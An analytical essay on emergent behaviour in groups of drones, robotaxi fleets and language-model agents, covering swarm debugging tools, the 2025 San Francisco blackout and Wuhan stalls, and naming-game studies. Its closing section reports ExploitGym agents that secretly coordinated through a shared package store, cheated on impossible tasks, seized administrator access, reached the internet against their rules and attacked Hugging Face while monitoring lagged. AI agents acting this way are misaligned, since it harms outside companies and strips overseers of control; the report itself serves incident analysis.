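Swarmbug, a tool by Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2021), automates this kind of test for swarms of drones. It reruns a flight with and without each object, including the other drones, and measures how much each one affected the swarm's behaviour. It then looks for settings that would change those effects, tests the new settings in simulation and ranks the repairs that work.

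In their main example, a lead drone and three followers fly in a diamond formation. A moving obstacle drives the first follower towards the third. The obstacle then approaches the third follower, which is trying to avoid both the obstacle and two of its neighbours while holding its place in the formation. These demands nearly cancel out, so the drone hardly moves and the obstacle hits it. Tracing the numbers through the code would have been very laborious, because the obstacle's position passes through several tables of 250,000 values before it affects the drone's next move.

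Swarmbug's preferred repair was to double the distance at which drones react to objects, from 0.3 to 0.6. With this setting, all 4,199 simulated test flights succeeded, and six real drones completed the mission safely. Jung and colleagues also tried 0.4, a value someone might choose when adjusting the setting by hand. It passed 200 simulated flights, but two of the real drones then collided.

Another repair succeeded in 96% of simulated flights but often made the drones stall or fly backwards when they detected an obstacle, even a distant one. Because a repair can replace one unwanted group behaviour with another, Swarmbug favours repairs that keep the swarm's behaviour close to the original. However, *CaRE* (2023), a study of faults in single robots, notes that Swarmbug can diagnose only bugs in the settings of swarm algorithms. It would miss a mistake in the logic of the rule for giving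 way unless changing a setting happened to fix it.

Tests on single components also become less informative as groups grow. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) show each language-model agent in a group a different fragment of a hidden flag and let the agents exchange guesses about the country. The researchers can replace one agent's fragment, keep everything else the same and see whether the group's answer changes. These replacements had less effect in larger groups, so for those the researchers used a statistical model of the whole population. Removal tests still suit a jam of five robots, even in a large swarm, but removing any one car from a city-wide traffic jam would probably change nothing.

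### Comparing the swarm with a digital twin

A digital twin is a live simulation that receives data from the real system. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a review, also requires the twin to make predictions and drive decisions about the real system. If data flow automatically only from the real system to the simulation, engineers call it a digital shadow, which is enough for tracing a cause. The review cites a survey in which fewer than 10% of studies of digital twins demonstrated any data flow from the simulation back to the real system.

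If simulated robots with the same rules also jam at the doorway, the rules and the layout are probably enough to explain the jam. If they pass through freely, the cause is likely something the simulation leaves out, such as a wet floor or a guest holding the door.

The investigator first has to stop feeding new positions into the twin, because a twin that constantly copies the real robots will show five stationary robots whatever the cause. A fair test starts from the positions recorded some time before the jam and lets the simulation run on its own, preferably many times with small variations, since a jam that forms in one run out of 100 is a different finding from one that forms in 90.

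A twin also goes out of date as wheels wear and people move the furniture. Chen, Tsai and colleagues therefore list continual validation as a requirement, which means repeatedly checking the simulation's predictions against reality. Without these checks, an investigator could mistake an error in the twin for real behaviour of the swarm.

### Software that detects and recovers

The SAFER framework (Batista de Melo, Ashrafiamiri and colleagues, 2022) combines detection with an automatic response. It sorts behaviour by whether it is correct and whether it is normal, meaning that the designer predicted it. A known bug is incorrect but normal, while useful behaviour that the designer did not predict is correct but anomalous. The framework's definition of emergent behaviour covers everything except correct, normal behaviour, so it includes faults that involve only one component.

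The SAFER framework has two detectors. The first checks fixed rules, such as a time limit on each step. The second is a neural network trained on records of normal operation, and it flags anything to which it assigns a low probability. After an alarm, SAFER can restart the program from the beginning or restore a copy of its last normal state.

Batista de Melo and colleagues tested the neural network on four small programs. They duplicated the test data and corrupted half of it, for example by changing how long a step had taken. The scores are averages over five kinds of corruption:

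| Program | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| One process produces data and another uses them | 0.82 |
| A number grows too large for its storage | 0.85 |
| Data spill over the memory reserved for them | 0.91 |
| A driverless vehicle's collision avoidance | 0.77 |

The overall average score was 0.84, using the best alarm threshold for each program. Since half the data were corrupt, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67, so the result for collision avoidance is less impressive than it seems. For one kind of corruption, a false reason for moving to the next step, the network scored 0.69 on collision avoidance and 0.67 on the first program, hardly better than flagging everything. It was much better at detecting steps that took an unusual amount of time.

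The network also raised a false alarm on about 16% of normal data and missed about 18% of corrupted data. If one record in 1,000 were abnormal in real use, only about one alarm in 200 would be correct. Restarting automatically after every alarm would then do more harm than good in most systems. Batista de Melo and colleagues fed the corrupted data directly into the detector, did not observe what dangerous situations might result, and assumed that the system's readings of its own state had no errors. The study therefore shows that the network can recognise altered records, but not how often it would catch a harmful interaction.

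Recovery is harder for a group of robots than for a program. If a robot is blocking a doorway, restoring its memory to an earlier state does not move it, and the other robots would still be waiting. Even if the software restored every robot's memory to the moment before the jam, the same rules could lead them back into it.

*Reasoning About Emergent Behaviors at Runtime*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Irvine, presents SAFER and two other tools, DRIVE and LOCoCAT. DRIVE monitors groups of cooperating members and detects dangers to the whole group by checking for breaches of local rules. In a case study of truck platoons, it detected every breach of the stated safety properties and took at most 11 milliseconds per query, in which time a truck at 90 km/h travels about 28 centimetres. LOCoCAT uses vehicle data to identify the type of anomaly, with an F1 score of up to 0.99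 within the first 50 milliseconds.

These speeds are promising for machines that must react immediately, but detection depends on suitable local rules. No robot at the doorway breaks the 100-second rule, so a search for local breaches would find nothing. Engineers could instead require each robot to move every 10 seconds. The share of stationary robots could then never reach 10% without a local breach, but every robot that paused alone in a corner would also cause an alarm.

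### Four possible verdicts

By this stage the people responsible for the cloakroom know what the breach was and what caused it, and they may also have some simulated repairs. They can stop the swarm, restrict it, tolerate the behaviour while monitoring it, or adopt the behaviour.

| Verdict | What it could mean at the doorway | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Clear the doorway, then halt all robots | A credible sign of serious harm, and a safe way to stop |
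| Restrict | Allow one robot near the doorway at a time | The conditions in which the harm occurs, and evidence that the restriction prevents them |
| Tolerate and watch | Leave the rules alone and record every jam | A known cause, little harm so far, and an indicator that would show if it got worse |
| Adopt | Make the behaviour part of the design | A repeatable benefit, a known cause, new tests and a revised safety case |

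Stopping a system should require less evidence about the cause than any other response, because the cause can be investigated once people are safe. But stopping can itself be dangerous. If a group of robots froze with five of them in a doorway, those five would block it, and grounding every drone over a flood would leave councils without a view of the water. Operators therefore need to know beforehand how the whole group can stop safely.

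A restriction lets the system keep working while developers look for a repair. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give the examples of lowering speeds and avoiding certain surroundings, and want the safety case to state such limits for as long as they apply. A restriction seems the best verdict for the doorway. The cause is known and the jam clears after 12 seconds, but more robots could join the same circle on a busier evening.

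To justify tolerating the jams, the operators would need a record of many harmless ones. If they observe 300 jams and none blocks a guest, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such jams would block one. This holds only if the jams are independent and resemble future ones, so a record from quiet evenings is little help in predicting what will happen at a large concert.

The recordings might instead show that the waiting robots line up along one side of the doorway, and that guests get through faster than when the robots arrive singly. The swarm would still break the 10% rule, but the behaviour would help the people the rule is meant to protect. In SAFER's terms it would be correct but anomalous, which Batista de Melo and colleagues take as a sign that the specification is incomplete. The developers could allow orderly queues, but the new limit would still have to detect a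 disorderly jam in the same place. They would have to repeat the tests with other swarm sizes and with faulty robots, and the cloakroom's staff would need their own evidence before relying on the queues.

Somebody also needs the authority to decide. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want a named organisation to collect the monitoring data, but they note that for driverless cars this work may involve fleet owners, manufacturers, repair centres and private owners in several countries. One company can restrict its own cloakroom robots in minutes, but six councils whose drones crowd over the same bridge would first have to agree on whose drones should leave.

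### Harms that nobody foresaw

Most of these judgements start from a limit set in advance, so a harm that nobody foresaw may never reach the people who could judge it. Fisher and colleagues make a similar criticism of certification, which generally assumes that a system will face a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change during the system's life. They doubt that this is true of complex autonomous systems. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method is open to the same objection, because it considers only events that "could foreseeably occur".

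The objection is weaker against limits on outcomes than against limits on causes. The 10% rule applies whether the robots stop because of a deadlock, flat batteries or spilled glue. Whoever set the rule had to foresee that standing still would be the problem, but not what would cause it. If the robots spent the evening dodging one another and delivered no coats, they would satisfy both the 10% rule and the 100-second rule. A limit on the time guests wait for their coats would catch this and many other failures that nobody had thought of.

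Comparison with a baseline can flag behaviour that breaks no limit, but a person then has to examine what the group is doing and judge whether it still serves the group's purpose.

For this reason, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend regular reviews of the safety case and all the indicators, including those that have not reached their triggers. They also treat incident reports from operators as a monitor, so people can report problems that the engineers had not thought to measure. The developers can then add a claim and a limit for such a problem, although by then the behaviour has usually occurred at least once.

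## What have driverless taxi fleets shown?

The public record of how driverless taxis behave as a group in operation is unusually full, because the cars get stuck where people can film them and cities log the complaints. This section covers the fleets of Waymo, a sister company of Google; Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors; and Baidu, a Chinese internet company. The cars drive themselves but can send questions to remote staff when a situation is unclear. Waymo's staff give advice and do not steer.

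The test for emergence is the one given earlier: would a single car have done the same thing alone, with the same inputs?

### Cars that honked at one another

In 2024 Waymo gave its cars a new feature that sounded the horn when another vehicle reversed too close. It also rented a car park in San Francisco where the cars gathered between rides. The feature set off chain reactions there, and the cars honked at one another through the night, according to heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night*.

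Neighbours were the first to notice late-night honking from Waymo's driverless cars in a San Francisco car park. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* dates the start of the honking to 28 July, and ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024) reported Waymo's explanation about two weeks later. Waymo then changed the software. According to *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved (for real this time)*, a livestream camera that software engineer Sophia Tung had pointed at the car park recorded more honking at 4 a.m. the next Saturday. Waymo then issued another patch.

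This is the clearest case of emergence in the record, because each car's horn worked as designed and a Waymo alone in the car park would have had nothing to honk at. The news page *Self-driving cars* quotes a Waymo spokesperson as saying that the feature worked well in the city but the company "didn't quite anticipate" how often it would sound in its own car parks. Parking a dozen cars together for one night and listening to them would probably have revealed the problem.

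### A blocked street and a mistaken diagnosis

Fortune (2023) reported that about ten Cruise cars stood "paralyzed" on two narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach district on the night of 11 August 2023. Local people messaged Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. By the next morning, a Cruise manager had told him that a music festival about four miles away had overloaded the mobile network and that remote advisers could not direct the cars (quoted in The Truth About Cars, *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*).

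Five days after the event, KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reported that Cruise had given a different account. Cruise said a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for a remote adviser. More pedestrians got in its way, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it. The cars drove on after about 15 minutes. Cruise still said that a slow network had delayed advice to several cars, and its field staff had to move some of them near the festival. Peskin replied that, whatever had stopped the cars, the advisers had failed to reach them in time.

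The test classifies the two explanations differently. A car that loses its connection may stop whether or not other cars are near, so a network failure alone would be a shared weakness. A queue behind a blocked car needs at least two cars and would disappear from a replay in which the first car kept moving, so the later account describes emergence. It is a very ordinary kind, since human drivers also queue behind a stalled van. A better network would help with lost connections, and sending fewer cars down the same narrow street would help with queues. Cruise said it had addressed the issues and saw no recurrence on the festival's remaining two days, but it did not specify the changes.

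### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and it stays still until they answer.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The city described the same evening in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together with the time of Waymo's public announcement, which Mission Local (2025) recorded, the two filings give this sequence:

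| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first dark signals appear |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. Emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call the hotline about a Waymo that has stopped an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
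| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of problem cars |
| Just after 7 p.m. | Waymo announces the suspension |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours, yet the fire crew had to move one at the substation long before requests surged. That may have been an isolated case, but the city's dispatchers clearly knew about the wider problem before the company announced anything. They called the hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

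The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car, and in seven a stationary Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle. SFMTA considers the total an undercount because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. It also says it is hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

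The figure of more than 1,500 counts stops. Several reports gave it as the number of stalled cars, but The Voice of San Francisco clarified that some cars stopped more than once. Waymo adds that the total includes stops for traffic and other causes. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's count, the rest were 62 cars collected by Waymo crews or tow trucks and two moved by first responders. But the city has records of first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

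Two days after the power cut, Waymo had still not explained why its cars stayed put for so long, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The next day, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation had created a backlog. Waymo withheld the number of stops at a hearing on 9 January, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and disclosed it on 30 January, almost six weeks after the power cut.

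By then Waymo had made two changes. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and an internal alert goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The alert works as a change-point detector and needs only data that Waymo already had on the night.

A single car asking for confirmation at a dark traffic signal would have received a prompt answer. The cars waited because hundreds of them sent the same question to the same staff. The long stops were therefore emergent, even though the cars affected one another through their requests to staff and not only on the road. They were also a result of shared software, since the surge in requests began with a confirmation rule that every car followed and that dated from Waymo's early deployment. According to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip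 Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, said that the event looked like an "operational management failure", which is consistent with this reading.

Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as a separate case.

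### How one cause swamps the remote staff

An example with invented numbers helps explain the backlog. A fleet has 300 cars and ten remote staff. Each request takes one person one minute, so the staff can answer ten a minute. On a normal day, each car sends an average of one request an hour because of a problem unrelated to the other cars', such as a badly parked lorry. The fleet therefore sends five requests a minute on average. They arrive unevenly, but by the standard queueing formula only about 4% have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is under a second. As long as the cars run into trouble independently, a minute with 30 or more requests should occur about once in 70 million years.

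Then the traffic lights fail, and every moving car starts to send a request once every ten minutes. The 300 cars now send 30 a minute, three times what the staff can answer. A car that is already waiting sends nothing further, so the backlog levels off when

cars still moving ÷ 10 minutes = 10 requests a minute.

Only 100 cars are then moving. Ten are getting an answer, 190 are waiting, and a new request takes 19 minutes to reach someone. Most of this happens quickly:

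| Minutes after the lights fail | Cars stopped | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Under a second |
| 5 | About 80 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | About 130 | 12 minutes |
| 20 | About 175 | 16 minutes |
| 30 | About 190 | 18 minutes |

The example leaves out cars blocking each other and assumes that staff work at their usual speed. If crowded streets made each request take two minutes, 250 of the 300 cars would end up stationary.

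A smaller power cut would not have revealed this. If only 30 of the cars were in the dark area, they would send three requests a minute and the other 270 would send 4.5. The staff can handle that total of 7.5, and they keep up until about 60 cars are affected. Waymo wrote that its confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages. It probably had, but success in outages the staff can keep up with is no evidence of how the rule will perform in larger ones.

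The company in the example could clear the backlog with about 30 staff instead of ten. It could also change the software so that cars in a blackout send a request every 40 minutes, which the original ten could handle. Waymo's blackout marking follows the second approach. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management said the company analyses demand closely and can add remote staff to match. Adding staff works when a surge builds over hours, but in the example 130 cars have stopped within ten minutes.

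In a post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) stated that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how large a surge in requests these agents could handle, because outsiders don't know the usual number of requests or how long each one takes.

### Wuhan, where the cars stopped for the same reason

On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger whose screen displayed a message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Callers alerted the police at around 9 p.m., and the police reported no injuries. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage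 in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some passengers were trapped in the cars for nearly two hours.

The next day the police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating. A later commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributed the malfunction to the cars losing contact with the company's cloud platform, after which each one carried out its minimum-risk procedure, which was to stop where it was. The commentary is not an official finding.

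If that explanation is right, the mass stop was not emergent, because a hundred cars had the same failure and any one of them would have stopped in the same way if it had lost its connection on an empty road. To a bystander, it would have looked like what happened in the San Francisco power cut, but extra remote staff could not have helped cars that were unable to contact them, so the fix has to be in the car. 凤凰网 describes a draft Chinese standard under which a driverless car must handle a lost connection with its own systems. Baidu suspended the Wuhan service, and most of the cars were still in storage in July. Later that month, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was again authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months.

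### Crowds and floods

Events in San Francisco later in 2026 are harder to classify and may not be emergent at all. After the fireworks on 4 July, about a dozen Waymos got stuck among crowds and closed roads. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, and that tow trucks had to remove several cars. A single electric car in the same jam would also have run out of charge, but a dozen stranded cars make the jam longer. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reported that the mayor contacted the state about Waymos making the traffic worse. No published figures separate the delay caused by the fleet from the delay caused by other traffic.

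Flooding is a simpler case because a car can drive into standing water without any interaction with other cars. Waymo recalled thousands of cars because a software fault let some of them do this. The company's response to flooding has changed. On 18 November it suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., on a morning when cars were blocking flooded junctions, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Five days later it stopped at 4 a.m., before the next storm, as the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported. Such a pause deals with both shared faults and group effects, but only if someone can forecast the conditions, and nobody forecast the substation fire.

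### What crash rates leave out

At the March hearing, Waymo told the supervisors that its cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious or worse injuries than human drivers do. The comparison is the company's own, but a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data also found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymos injure nobody. If the 88% figure is even roughly right, the benefit is large, and none of the events above cancels it.

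Crash counts provide almost no information about driverless cars that stop and block emergency vehicles. A stationary car that hits nobody is not counted, even if an ambulance is stuck behind it. If the delay harmed the patient, the crash figures would not include that harm. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found the same combination of good crash figures and disrupted emergency responses more widely.

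Counting stops instead of crashes would not be enough, because an average per mile ignores when and where the stops happen. The 1,593 stops in San Francisco happened within 11 hours in one part of the city. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 208 million a year, so over a year those stops average one every 130,000 miles. Four or five stops a day, scattered across the country, would give the same average, and hardly anyone would notice them.

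Rates per mile also don't show the effect of fleet growth. If the invented company doubled both its cars and its staff, each car would wait just as long in a blackout and the rates per mile would stay the same, but 400 cars would be stopped on the same streets instead of 200. SFMTA says more generally that the risk to the whole system rises with the number of vehicles, and it wants each company's required emergency planning to grow with its fleet.

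More useful measures would be the largest number of cars stopped at once in one district, the time until all of them have moved, and the time a dispatcher spends on hold. The city itself can measure only the hold time. For the other two, it needs the number, duration and location of the stops, and Waymo treats the detailed records as confidential.

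## What have groups of language-model agents shown?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a prompt, chooses an action and receives the result. Unlike with taxis on a city street, an experimenter can store every input and output and run the same group again from the start. Two laboratory studies used this to look for behaviour that arises when agents interact. In July 2026, a far larger group of agents that nobody had meant to create broke into another company's systems.

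### Conventions among agents that meet in pairs

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Each round, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see its own last five rounds, but its prompt didn't mention a group. The list appeared in a new random order every time, so two agents couldn't match simply by both taking the first letter.

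All the agents in a group ran on the same model. The researchers tried three versions of Meta's Llama and one of Anthropic's Claude, and groups running each model came to use a single letter. For three of the four models this took about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

Ten equivalent letters should each win about a tenth of the time, but some won far more often than others. A group can favour a letter because each agent already prefers it. When the list contains the whole alphabet, agents with no history overwhelmingly choose A, and the groups settle on A. On a ten-letter list without A, however, Claude and the oldest Llama showed no significant preference in their first choices, yet their groups still favoured particular letters.

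To find out why, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M. These are the results for Llama 3.1:

| Rounds the agent has played | Share choosing M |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.8% |
| 1 | 48.7% |
| 2 | 56.3% |

The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but the third is not. Much of the difference comes from agents that have failed to match twice. Those that tried M and then Q go back to M 85% of the time, while those that tried Q and then M go back to Q only 45% of the time. In a group, this small lean toward M makes it slightly more common, so agents match on M more often and then keep using it.

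Flint Ashery and colleagues say the bias can emerge among agents that are individually unbiased, but this is true only of agents without a history. A single agent given an invented record of two failures would lean towards M, with no group present. The group produces such histories and amplifies their effect. Testers can therefore look for some group effects with little effort by giving one agent the inputs that a group would give it, though they still have to guess which inputs those are.

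In another experiment, the researchers took groups that had long agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. The share of these added agents needed to switch the whole group ranged across models from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. Controlled experiments with people suggest about 25%. The 2% figure came from a larger group of agents with shorter memories, so the models are not strictly comparable. But groups running the same model also gave up one letter much more readily than the other, and some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter they held less firmly without any added agents.

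### Did the agents already know the game?

Language models learn from text that includes papers about naming games, so Barrie and Törnberg argued that the agents might have recognised the game and reproduced its known outcome. They also considered agreement trivial, because an agent that has just matched another agent's letter will naturally keep choosing it.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that keeping a successful letter can prevent agreement across the group, since different pairs first match on different letters. They also asked each model five times whether it faced one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. A model that was reproducing a known result about populations would presumably have answered differently. A few agents that stuck to another letter could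 also change the group's choice, which would not happen if the group were following a script towards a fixed letter.

The argument from the stubborn agents is stronger. A model's answer to a question about a game is weak evidence of how it plays, and according to the reply, the agents didn't rigidly follow the strategy they gave when asked. But the critics can be right about training without affecting the main result, because where an agent's rule came from is a separate question from whether the group's behaviour arises through interaction. The models probably did learn from text that repeating what worked is a good strategy, just as a robot gets its rule for giving way from a programmer.

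### Telling coordination from coincidence

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game that a group cannot win by agreeing. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's proposals or know how many agents there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 253. If all ten agents propose 25, the total is 250, which is too low. If they all move up to 26, the total is 260, which is too high. As long as they act alike, they will keep swinging between the two. They can win if, say, three propose 26 and seven propose 25. Some agents therefore have to behave differently from others, without being able to arrange who does what.

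Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the plain condition, every agent received the same instructions. In the second, each agent also received a persona with an occupation and personality traits. In the third, agents received personas and were also told to think about what other agents might do.

Riedl calculated the score Ψ, with the group's error as the marker, and compared the result with shuffled versions of the same records. One kind of shuffling mixed up which agent had made which proposal. Another shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another, which preserved each agent's own rhythm but broke any alignment between agents. Riedl also measured how much three agents' proposals together revealed about the group's next error. The table gives p-values corrected for bias in small samples. A low value means strong evidence of an effect,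 but the effect may still be small.

| Condition | Ψ above zero | Three agents' proposals predict the next error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.97 |
| Personas | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.85 |
| Personas and thinking about others | 0.02 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The two measures gave opposite results for the plain groups. These groups showed the strongest evidence of emergence by Ψ, but three of their agents together gave almost no information about where the group was heading. Swings in the group's total may explain this. If the total is too high in one round and too low in the next, each error predicts the next one well even though no agent is doing anything useful. A positive Ψ is therefore poor evidence that a group is working together on its task.

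The instruction to think about others changed how agents coordinated but did not significantly change how often groups won, which was about the same in all three conditions. Riedl found that groups did better when they combined overlap between the agents, which kept them on the same goal, with synergy, which let them take different roles (p = 0.014 for the interaction). Neither predicted success by itself. A separate test of whether the instruction helped by increasing synergy fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.053).

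A bigger obstacle to using the method on a running system is that an operator with one group of agents could not use this test to tell whether that group was coordinating. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on the Ψ test against shuffled data, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The evidence comes from pooling all the groups, whose p-values were together lower than chance would explain. Pooling can reveal a small real effect, but it would also make a small flaw in the shuffled baseline look like one. Riedl repeated the analysis with other corrections and other models and got similar results, which makes a flaw less likely.

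The study covers a single task, and some of its measures cover only pairs. The weakest of the five models, a small Llama, mostly failed to stop the swings. Another, Qwen3, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning about how to reconcile its own search with the group's feedback.

### Many copies of one model

Every group in both studies ran on copies of one model. Copies tend to give the same answer to the same question, so a group of them can look coordinated even when no agent has influenced another. Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome, and that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can supply only redundant information.

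This criterion correctly excludes ten agents that all give the same memorised answer, but it also excludes a convention that has fully formed. Once all 24 agents say M, observing any one of them is enough to know what the whole group does, as with the ten drones that always fly at the same height. Yet the convention formed because the agents met. A convention and a shared habit can leave identical final records, so an information score calculated from the final record can't distinguish them.

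The word "cloned" can also mislead, because two copies of a model with different histories can behave quite differently, as the players of the naming game did. In Riedl's plain condition, the agents had the same instructions and differed only through chance variation in their answers, yet those groups passed the Ψ test.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing what the agents receive from one another:

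| Comparison | If the model simply has a favourite answer | If the agents influence one another |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each agent alone | They agree as often as in the group | They agree much less often |
| Repeat the whole run | Every group gives the same answer | Each group agrees internally, but groups may differ |
| Replace the messages with ones from another run | Little changes | Agents follow the substituted messages |
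| Mix agents that run on different models | Agents divide by model | Agreement can cross between models |

Suppose each agent alone chooses A 90% of the time. If 24 such agents never interacted, they would all choose A in about 8% of runs. If groups that do interact end up unanimous in 95% of runs, the shared preference explains why they chose A, and interaction explains most of the unanimity. If 24 separate agents chose from a list of ten letters with no preference, they would all agree about once in 10²³ runs, so a shared preference can't account for the agreement that Flint Ashery and colleagues observed on such lists.

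No single comparison is enough to show why a group agrees. Groups may keep reaching M because of a bias that develops through interaction, so the same result in every run does not prove that the agents started with a common answer. Testing groups that mix different models would be a useful further check, and Flint Ashery and colleagues list it as future work. But developers train different models on much of the same text, which could also explain why they agree.

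### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger group than those in the two laboratory studies formed by accident. In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and several hundred went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

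OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research carried out the investigation. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

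According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The trouble began mostly with agents whose tasks were impossible, so they could pass only by cheating. Agents on the board pooled their attempts to cheat. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them.

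The agents also divided the work. One agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted its assignments passed parts of them on to others. The agents adopted words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another's work, but conflicts still occurred. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information.

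Much of this effort was based on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer the test required. But they assumed the scoring software would also check how they got it, which OpenAI had not set it up to do. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. As with the non-existent contact list in AI Village, agents passed on an assumption that none of them had confirmed, but with far worse results.

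OpenAI's report describes the motive differently, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. If the agents were instead trying to learn how the scoring works, hiding the solutions better would do little to stop them. METR's account of the motive is more detailed and draws on the agents' written reasoning, though other agents selected and summarised much of that material.

### What monitoring saw and missed

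The attack was not the first sign of trouble. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another in the package store |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents and find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
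| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store crash. Responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity at OpenAI |
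| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |

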